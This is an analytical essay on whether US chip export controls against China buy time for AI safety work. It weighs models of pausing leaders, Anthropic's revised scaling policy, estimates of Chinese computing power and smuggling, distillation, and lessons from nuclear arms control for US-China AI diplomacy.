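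A leader with a six-month lead can pause for longer than six months before the follower catches up. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. In Gan's baseline, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start, and a six-month lead allows a pause of about 12 months.

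The table gives the model's chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world while the follower keeps racing.

| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Pauses for 12 months but does no safety research | 71% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Does the same for 13.5 months, with the follower's own research slowed by a quarter | 24% |
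| Does the same for 15.2 months, with diffusion to the follower halved | 18% |

Gan uses the slower research to represent restrictions on hardware, and the lower diffusion to represent better protection of the leader's algorithms. In this model, a pause with safety research removes 51 percentage points of risk, and a hardware restriction removes about 5 more. The six-month lead may already be partly due to existing chip controls, so those 5 points better represent the benefit of tightening controls than the benefit of having any.

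A restriction would be worth much more if it persuaded a leader to pause instead of racing. Raising the chance of a 12-month pause by 10 percentage points would cut the risk by about 5 points, as much as the slower research does for a leader already committed to pausing. The best safety argument for restrictions is therefore that they make leaders more willing to pause, which matters more than how long leaders can pause.

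Gan's results also depend heavily on what happens after the leader finishes. In the table, Gan assumes that the danger then ends in both countries, perhaps because the leader uses its AI to prevent a disaster elsewhere. If the follower carries on instead, the risk is 99 per cent with a full-speed race and 94 per cent with the 12-month pause, because a careless rival can build the same thing shortly after a cautious leader does.

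Sharing safety research helps a great deal. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the 94 per cent falls to 47. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. But Rendall and colleagues point out that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder to cooperate on essential safety work.

The effect of a lead also depends on when the leader slows down. In Gan's model, a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk makes it slow down most when its systems are most dangerous. Ignoring the follower, this lowers the chance that the leader's project causes a catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65. But it raises the risk for the world from 80 per cent to 97, because the leader spends longer near the end, which gives the follower time to catch up with equally powerful but less safe systems. Slowing down steadily works better. If the leader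 devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to advancing capabilities and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the risk is 41 per cent.

The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan had to assume how quickly safety research would produce results, so none of these percentages is a forecast. Someone who thinks a year of research would reveal little about how to control superintelligence should expect far less from a pause.

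### Fewer projects to stop

A related argument for restrictions is that AI development is easier to halt when fewer projects are capable of advancing it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues worry that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. If advanced chips are hard to obtain, most of these programmes will never reach the frontier, and a government or international body that wants to stop development will have fewer people to persuade.

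The model by Armstrong and colleagues offers only partial support. With an enmity of 1 and everyone's skill public, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 83 per cent to 67, but removing just one of the five lowers it only to 80. The remedy the researchers had in mind was to encourage teams to merge, which reduces enmity as well as the number of teams. A country that has lost access to chips, by contrast, may keep trying and become more hostile.

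Someone persuaded by Tegmark's argument that the AI race is a suicide race might want to restrict the rival and also stop their own side's project. That person does not expect their own side's AI development to go well, but can consistently support restricting the rival's.

Amodei comes fairly close to this position. He wants tight controls on China, and in September 2026 he called for "pacing the frontier", which Fudenberg and Koh describe as slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. But he wants to slow the American project, not halt it, and Anthropic is still building more powerful systems.

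In Gan's model, a follower that makes any progress of its own eventually catches a leader that has stopped development completely. Restricting the rival can delay this, but the leader's halt can't last unless the rival stops too. People who want both a restriction and a halt at home therefore still need an agreement eventually, and have to ask whether the restriction makes one less likely.

### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

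The argument so far assumes that a leader with time to spare will use it for safety, as a sufficiently worried leader does in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But they also note that certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident frontrunner to race. A leader that is sure of winning can wait, but it may also be tempted to race because success seems close.

Anthropic's conduct is a good test because the company has promised to slow down and has publicly argued for a lead that would make slowing down possible. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and its new policy doesn't commit it to pausing if it lacks a significant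 lead over its competitors.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the change wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The writer accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

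This episode supports part of Amodei's argument. A company with an unusual interest in safety found that it couldn't promise to stop while others were close behind, which is what he had said would happen to countries. The episode also exposes a weakness, because a promise to pause with a significant lead is useful only if the company judges its lead to be significant, and it has a commercial reason not to. The policy is also voluntary, and the company revised it four more times between February and July, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

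However, leading companies will sometimes give up time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they both paused some of their work during the summer and autumn of 2026. These pauses support restrictions only if the companies would not have paused with a smaller lead over China. If they stopped because a particular system or test had become too dangerous to continue, they might have done so however close their rivals were. In that case, the pauses are a reason to think better of the companies but not to value a longer lead.

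Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more ambitious. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Some critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits.

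The essay is good evidence that the heads of leading laboratories see a need to slow down, but weaker evidence that they will. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed on its own to the first of the essay's three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two steps, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, depend on others. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, but it would lose some of its lead if it slowed down.

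President Trump has refused to slow AI development, which matters here because the government partly decides how a national lead is used. An administration that sees AI as a contest to win will probably use a larger lead to get further ahead. A later president might decide differently, so a lead gained now could still be useful, but only if it lasted until then.

The threat from China can also become a reason for fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety oversight to gain a short-term lead, and asks whether the lead is worth it. Amodei hopes that a comfortable lead would weaken the argument that regulation lets China win. It might, but politicians who dislike regulation can say, as companies can, that any lead is too small.

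### The lead over China and the lead over the company next door

An American company that slows down can lose its lead to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up. Suppose the best American developer is 12 months ahead of the best Chinese developer but only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. Acting alone, it can spend two months on safety without losing first place. If tighter chip controls increased the lead over China to 18 months, it would still have only two months for safety.

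The same is true in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when every team's skill is public. The leader's safety level depends on the gap between the best team and the second best, so holding back the third or fourth makes no difference. Soon after r1 appeared, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, compared with one in China. If the second-best developer is American, restricting China doesn't relieve the most direct pressure on the leader.

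Domestic competition can also affect how the industry spends its money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts it towards speed. American companies may be less hostile to each other than the United States is to China, which would reduce the danger. But they compete for the same customers and investors, and Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

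Amodei told ChinaTalk that American companies "can all be brought under the same law", so they can slow down together, each knowing that the others are taking the same precautions. He doesn't think anything similar is possible between the United States and China, so he wants legislation to address competition among American companies and restrictions to address competition with China.

Restrictions on China and a law slowing every American developer depend on each other. The law would let Chinese developers catch up, so the size of the American lead determines how long the slowdown could last. Without the law, American companies are likely to use up the time gained from restrictions by racing one another. In Greenblatt's terms, restrictions fit Plan B, in which the government secures a lead and uses it, much better than Plan C, in which a company can use only its own lead. The argument for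 restricting China to gain time is therefore weak as long as the US government leaves the pace of development to the companies.

The government could instead combine the leading American projects into one, which would end the domestic race and make the whole lead over China available for safety work. Armstrong and colleagues' advice to merge teams supports this. But a single national project would give very few people control of superintelligence, so Katzke and Futerman's warning about a coup would fully apply.

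## How far restrictions change who leads

The value of a lead can justify a restriction only if the restriction affects who leads or by how much. Supporters of American chip controls expect them to leave Chinese developers with fewer chips, so that they can train only smaller models and run fewer copies of them. Supporters also expect the shortage to limit experiments, which would slow Chinese research and cause the models to fall further behind.

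Chip restrictions might not keep the United States ahead. Chinese companies might get chips some other way, or need fewer of them because they copy American models. They might learn of American discoveries soon enough that their own slower research hardly matters. Even with slightly less advanced AI, China might gain more than the United States by putting it to better use.

### Computing power in the two countries

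*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate uses customs records and data on Chinese production. To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed.

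Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead assigns chips to their owners, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. On that basis, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include both.

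| Source of China's computing power | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is a little more than an eighth of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the world. A second ChinaTalk writer independently reached nearly the same number by starting from what Chinese models need. The figure for legal purchases is fairly reliable because it comes from public companies' filings. The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations that depend on a few reports and a lot of judgement. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing clusters as a minimum because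 China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

China probably has between a twentieth and a sixth of the world's AI computing power, and the United States has several times as much. But these shares count all AI chips, and the leading developers probably use less than half of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A country with a tenth of the world's chips could still attempt a very large training run if it put enough of them into one project.

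China doesn't seem to be close to doing that. Huawei, its leading chip designer, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the site's capacity at 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. China's estimated total capacity is more than twice that of the Tennessee site, but over a third of China's capacity is abroad and many companies share the rest.

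### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The surest way for China to escape the controls is to make its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, its output would equal about 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent. The top of Epoch's range is 6 per cent. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports a similar analysis in which Huawei's share falls from 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, on assumptions the analysis describes as highly optimistic.

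Epoch bases its estimate mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect, but Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei might produce around 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. If China's memory industry grew very fast, Huawei could produce as much computing power in 2030 as 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips provide, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

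The best evidence that export controls hold China back is that Huawei lacks advanced memory and the machines that print the finest circuits, both of which the controls withhold. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own versions of those machines until after 2030.

The comparison between Huawei and Nvidia leaves out other suppliers on both sides, such as Google and Amazon in the United States and Cambricon in China. It also uses peak speed, which overstates Huawei's relative performance because Huawei's software is less mature and uses less of each chip's capacity. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

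However, peak speed understates how useful Huawei's chips are for answering users' requests, because that work often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output using only Chinese memory rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. The controls may therefore restrict China's use of AI somewhat less than its training of new models.

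### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's computing power but only 3 per cent of the world's. Smuggling on that scale weakens the controls considerably but leaves China far behind the United States in computing power.

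Epoch estimated the scale of smuggling both from the number of chips that had disappeared from legitimate supply chains and from the number that dealers in China were selling. Prosecutors and journalists have alleged that almost 300,000 H100 equivalents were diverted, although courts have yet to test most of these claims. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators find between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with a central guess of 25 per cent, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

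China's trade records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports on a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. The developers could have smuggled those chips or rented them abroad.

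Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the most uncertain. ChinaTalk doubted they were much use for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data between countries. A reader replied that China's limits on sending users' data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle. The Financial Times, which Anthropic cites, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance now train their best models in South-East Asian data centres, so neither obstacle seems decisive.

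The American rule of November 2026 targets this route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply even to chips already in a foreign data centre, if the owner starts using them to serve Chinese companies. If the rule removed all of China's rented computing power and nothing replaced it, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

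The real loss will probably be smaller, since some companies will use smuggled or Chinese chips. Data centres that already served Chinese customers had 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA, so the effect will not be clear before 2027.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. In May 2023, Chinese models trailed American ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026). For March 2026, the index lists the best American model at 1,503 and the best Chinese model at 1,464 on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Under the usual formula for such rankings, people would prefer the American model only about 56 per cent of the time.

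The gap narrowed while the controls were in force, and Brookings cites the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba as a sign that the controls have limited effect. But Chinese developers might have caught up faster, or overtaken American ones, if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. Arena is also better at measuring which answers people like than at finding differences on very hard problems.

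Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" but admits that such estimates are uncertain. To show why even a short lead matters for security, the company cites Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, which could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared his country's position to sharpening swords while the other side had a machine gun. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against critical American infrastructure.

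None of this evidence comes from giving both countries' models the same hacking tasks, which would measure the lag directly. A lag of a few months in hacking could matter more than the same lag in conversation, because the side with the better model can look for weaknesses in the other's systems before anyone has repaired them.

#### How much copying explains

Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of skilled researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation (training on American models' answers). It cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese developers use distillation as a shortcut instead of building their own sources of training data. It also mentions an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door".

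Chinese developers clearly use distillation, as Reuters found in their own papers and patents. It is much less clear how many months this saves them. Anthropic considers distillation a main reason for China's progress, but it sells the models that these developers copy, so its view needs independent support.

If Anthropic is right, chip controls alone can't produce a long lead, because distilling each new American model helps Chinese developers catch up. The controls would still slow them somewhat, since distillation also takes computing power. But a government that wanted a long lead would also have to limit access to the models.

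### The lag without controls

The counterfactual reading depends on how much shorter China's lag would be if the controls ended. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* provides numbers for a rough calculation. It equates ten times as much computing power with a lead of about one to two years. It also cites Institute for Progress projections of how much computing power each country would add in 2026 under different policies.

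The last column of the table extends the post's rule to other ratios, assuming each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time.

| Policy | American additions compared with Chinese | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|
| Controls with no smuggling | 31 times | 18–36 months |
| Controls with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times | 12–24 months |
| Sales to China of the advanced chip then under discussion | About 2 times | 4–7 months |

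On these figures, leaky controls add roughly 8 to 17 months of lead compared with selling China good chips, and better enforcement would add another 6 to 12. These would be large effects, but the same calculation implies that China should already be one or two years behind, while most estimates put it only months behind. Either Chinese developers make up the difference by copying and by renting chips, or computing power matters less than the rule implies. In both cases, the effect of the controls is probably smaller than the table suggests.

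The controls are also not the only reason for the American lead. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI is 23 times higher in the United States than in China. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without controls, Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones because they had less money to spend.

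Companies with Chinese ties would have bought many more chips than they have. By May 2026, they had asked the American government for permission to buy more than 3.4 million. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so if most of the requests were for chips of that class, their combined computing power would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

The first controls probably raised p, the chance that one's own project leads, more than further controls would. A country with twice its rival's computing power could easily lose the lead. One with ten times as much is already the favourite, and going from 10 to 31 times would mainly lengthen its lead. The case for tighter controls now therefore depends on the value of a longer lead as well as on who leads.

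### Whether denial builds the rival's industry

The main objection to this reasoning is that denying China chips encourages it to make its own. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had billions of dollars of sales at stake when he argued this, but people with no such interest argue it too. Brookings says that the controls let increasingly capable Chinese chips replace American ones, and gives the example of GLM-5, a model with strong coding abilities that the Chinese company Zhipu built using only domestic chips.

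Some evidence supports the objection. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to win about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them.

Epoch AI describes how restrictions on Nvidia's chips could start a cycle that strengthens Huawei. Developers who can't get Nvidia's chips use Huawei's and find faults in its software. Huawei fixes the faults, which makes its chips more attractive, so more developers use them. This cycle has not gone far yet, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

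Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Anthropic points to the Made in China 2025 strategy and a state investment fund for chips, both of which began years earlier. Astral Codex Ten adds that the Chinese government could keep supporting its own chipmakers even if foreign chips are cheaper. It would probably use American chips and develop Chinese ones at the same time.

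The case of Nvidia's H200 chip supports this reply, because China pursued self-reliance even when it could have bought American chips. After Washington allowed sales, Beijing restricted imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. A Georgetown University researcher said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

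Even so, the controls could have strengthened a drive that already existed. Beijing turned away the H200s after three years of American restrictions, and it might have been less wary of relying on Nvidia if Washington had never cut off supplies. For the same reason, easing the controls now may not undo whatever they did to speed up China's efforts.

The effect also depends on which products a government withholds. Withholding finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while withholding memory and chip-making tools limits how much they can produce. Huawei is currently limited by supply, so extra customers can raise its profits and pay for new factories but can't relieve its shortage of memory. The objection is therefore weak for the next few years and becomes stronger as China's factories grow.

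Controls can also change the direction of Chinese research. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for being unable to print finer ones. Epoch notes that American rules don't cover many of the tools this requires. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these tools, got 45 per cent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. Huawei doesn't expect to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, and success is far from certain.

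### If superintelligence is close, or far away

If the controls speed up China's chip industry, the United States loses the ability to cut China off later, and Chinese chipmakers might eventually overtake American ones. China would have had access to good chips anyway, since it could have bought them without the controls. Whether the loss of American leverage and a possible Chinese lead in chipmaking matter depends on when superintelligence arrives.

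If powerful AI arrives in two or three years, China's chip industry will develop too late to matter. Huawei will still be far behind, and Chinese developers will depend on the chips they can buy, rent or smuggle. Chips sold next year matter more than those already in use, because total computing power is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of new AI chips doubles every nine months. If that continues, today's chips will provide only about 16 per cent of the world's AI computing power in two years, and 6 per cent in three.

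If superintelligence is fifteen years away, today's chips will be long obsolete when it arrives, and the lead will depend on who has the better chip industry in about 2040. One contributor to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of Huawei's systems, thinks China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then, China might have mastered the most advanced chip-printing machines, while American companies might be short of electricity. If controls caused China to overtake a few years sooner, they could leave the United States worse placed when superintelligence arrived.

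Selling chips now, keeping China dependent and cutting it off when superintelligence is near might suit a long timeline, but the plan requires Washington to recognise the right moment and act despite pressure from the companies that profit from sales. It also requires China to stay dependent, which Beijing's treatment of the H200 makes doubtful.

Someone can favour controls without thinking that superintelligence is probably close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controls raise the chance of an American lead by 15 percentage points if superintelligence comes soon and lower it by 5 points if it comes late. If who leads matters equally in both cases, controls are worthwhile when the chance of an early arrival is above one in four. If controls instead lowered the chance of an American lead by 15 points in the late case, the threshold would be one in two.

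#### The Brookings argument

Brookings argues for loosening chip controls on the grounds that AI progress has levelled off. It starts from an article by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who wrote that chip policy depends heavily on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. Sullivan and Feldman favour controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable. Brookings accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been imminent, but argues that the leading models have become hard to tell apart and that future gains will come from useful applications. In that case, the controls mainly cause American companies to lose their Chinese customers.

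The conditional part of this argument is reasonable, but the claim about progress is outdated. Brookings published it in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, and its description of modest improvements doesn't fit a model that changed how quickly a major browser's makers could find security flaws. Anyone who wants to loosen the controls now needs a better reason than a plateau in AI progress, though rapid progress doesn't prove that superintelligence is near.

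Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive don't settle the question either. Anthropic expects it by 2028, while the experts surveyed in 2023, before forecasts shortened, gave even odds that AI would outperform people by 2047. These forecasts are of somewhat different things, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that its technology is about to change the world. But the nearly twenty years between the two dates include both the period when chip controls would matter most and the period when they might backfire.

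### Sudden and gradual progress

The value of a few extra months also depends on how fast AI improves near the end of the race. If AI takes over most AI research, progress could speed up enormously. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace, and the leader might be too far ahead to catch before its rival could respond.

Computing power would matter even more in that case, because it would determine how many AI researchers each side could run. Anthropic argues that more computing power already leads to more discoveries, which then let the same computing power achieve more. If progress were sudden, a restriction that had seemed to make little difference for years could decide the outcome. But the rival could also undo the restriction's effect by stealing the leader's model once, if it had enough chips to run it.

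If progress is gradual, having the best model is one advantage among several. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow", in which China accepts being a year or two behind on models and concentrates on using them in factories, robots, drones and weapons, where it already has strong industries. The post argues that this makes sense only for a government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon, because an advantage in drones would count for little against a superintelligence.

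Anthropic's worse scenario for 2028 follows a similar pattern. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the competition as a test of each country's whole economic and political system. On this view, ordinary American decisions about electricity supply or the use of AI in hospitals could affect the outcome as much as chip controls.

Chip controls would still have some effect on a gradual course, since every robot or office that uses AI needs computing power. They would slow China's adoption of AI at home and leave it with fewer chips to sell abroad. But an older chip that can't train a leading model can often run a good one, so the controls would probably hold back China's use of AI less than its research. It's also possible that neither side would ever clearly win. The controls would then change how much each country gained from AI, and p would be a poor guide to their value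 because it treats the lead as something that one side either has or doesn't.

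## What restrictions do to the chances of agreement and war

A restriction that doesn't change who leads can still make an agreement or a war more likely. In the formula, its effect on agreement is a change in q. Supporters and critics of the American controls disagree about the size of that change, and even about whether q goes up or down.

### Antagonism and leverage

Part of the critics' case is that controls may damage trust by angering Chinese leaders and confirming their suspicion that Washington means to keep China subordinate whatever it promises. But controls that work also enlarge the American lead, which the United States would have to give up in an equal deal. That makes a deal harder to sell in Washington, even if Beijing takes no offence.

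Supporters reply that a country that can buy all the chips it wants has little reason to accept limits on using them. A country that is short of chips might accept limits to get more. If it also expects to lose an unrestricted race, it has another reason to want the race stopped.

Controls that hurt China create leverage only if China wants what the United States is withholding and believes it will get it by accepting a deal and not otherwise. The United States also has to be willing to part with it. Trading the controls away would give up much of any lead they had secured, so no one can count on them for both a two-year lead and a deal.

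Renting out computing power might be a safer concession than selling chips. If a deal collapses, America can't recall chips it has sold, but it can cut off rented computing power in a third country.

### Whether China would accept an inferior position

A fuller version of alesziegler's argument holds that China is unlikely to accept having less capable AI than America, and America wouldn't accept the reverse. On this view, the realistic possibilities are a continuing race or the same limit on both countries' AI.

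The argument relies on the Chinese Communist Party's account of history, in which foreign powers exploited a technologically backward China for a century, from the First Opium War to the Communist victory in 1949. Chinese leaders are determined not to let that happen again. China was behind in nearly everything in 1990 and now leads in several technologies, so they also have reason to think they can catch up in AI.

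If this is right, a deal made while China is behind requires America to either stop and let China catch up or reduce its own capabilities. Either would take a lot of trust, and America would give up more the longer its lead.

A ceiling could be set above what either country has now, which would make the sacrifice less immediate. If America is six months ahead and both countries agree to stop at a level America will reach in a year, America will then wait six months at the ceiling for China to catch up. With a two-year lead it would wait two years, and China would have to trust it not to go further in that time. A larger lead therefore means that America gives up more under the deal and that China has a greater need for good verification.

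Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks on cooperation. This suggests that China might be more willing to bargain if it lost hope of catching up. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives some support to the opposite view, since a laggard that is moderately far behind refuses to match a pause it would have matched if the two sides were level. A lead large enough to discourage Beijing might also persuade Washington that it didn't need a deal.

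### The Cold War record

By the same argument, nuclear arms treaties may not have been possible until the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. The table gives approximate totals for each country's stockpile. The American numbers come from declassified records, and the Soviet ones are outside researchers' estimates.

| Year | Proposal or treaty | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
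|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan (failed) | 9 | 0 |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 28,000 | 4,200 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 29,600 | 9,400 |
| 1972 | SALT I | 26,500 | 14,500 |

In the Baruch Plan, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. The plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. The Soviet refusal fits the parity thesis, although Stalin also disliked foreign inspection and might have rejected even an equal deal.

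**The test ban.** In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. America had nearly seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so the two sides reached this agreement without parity. But the treaty applied the same rule to everyone, left existing arsenals alone and allowed testing underground. The superpowers had also agreed that June to set up a hotline.

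China denounced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a fraud and tested its first nuclear bomb the following year. This is uncomfortably close to the case of AI, since a Chinese government was refusing a ban designed by countries that were ahead of it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. It recognises five nuclear powers, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, the other members got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, and many already had a superpower's protection. China joined only in 1992, as one of the five. The treaty shows that many countries will accept a lasting inferior position, but China's conduct gives little reason to expect that it would.

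In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the superpowers limited their main nuclear weapons for the first time, freezing the number of missile launchers and restricting missile defences. America still had nearly twice as many warheads, but the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, and each could destroy the other. The US Congress then asked that future treaties not leave America with lower limits than the Soviet Union, so Washington, too, was demanding equality.

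The suggestion about near-parity therefore fits limits on the weapons themselves but not arms control in general. Satellites that could count missiles arrived in the 1960s, and they may explain the timing of those limits just as well as parity does.

A rising power will sometimes accept less than parity, as Japan did in a 1922 treaty that limited its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of America's or Britain's. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would withdraw from the treaty.

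If AI follows the nuclear pattern, America and China could agree to a hotline or a shared rule on testing while America is well ahead. They probably wouldn't agree to cap capabilities until China was close behind, unless the deal offered China eventual equality.

### Diplomacy under the controls

Beijing describes the controls as hostile. After Washington announced the rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). If Chinese leaders believe these accusations, they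 will presumably put less weight on American promises about AI.

Chinese commentators have criticized Anthropic in particular. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) harshly faults the company for calling for tougher measures instead of dialogue. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes columns accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy for objecting to distillation after training its own models on data scraped without permission. One outlet said the company was invoking a Chinese threat to win a contract dispute with the Pentagon. These articles appeared in a censored press, so they are weak evidence of what the public or the leadership privately thinks.

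Even so, the two governments have kept talking. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first dialogue on AI as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit in Washington later that month, the governments agreed to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses the term "SI". China also wants the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

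Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

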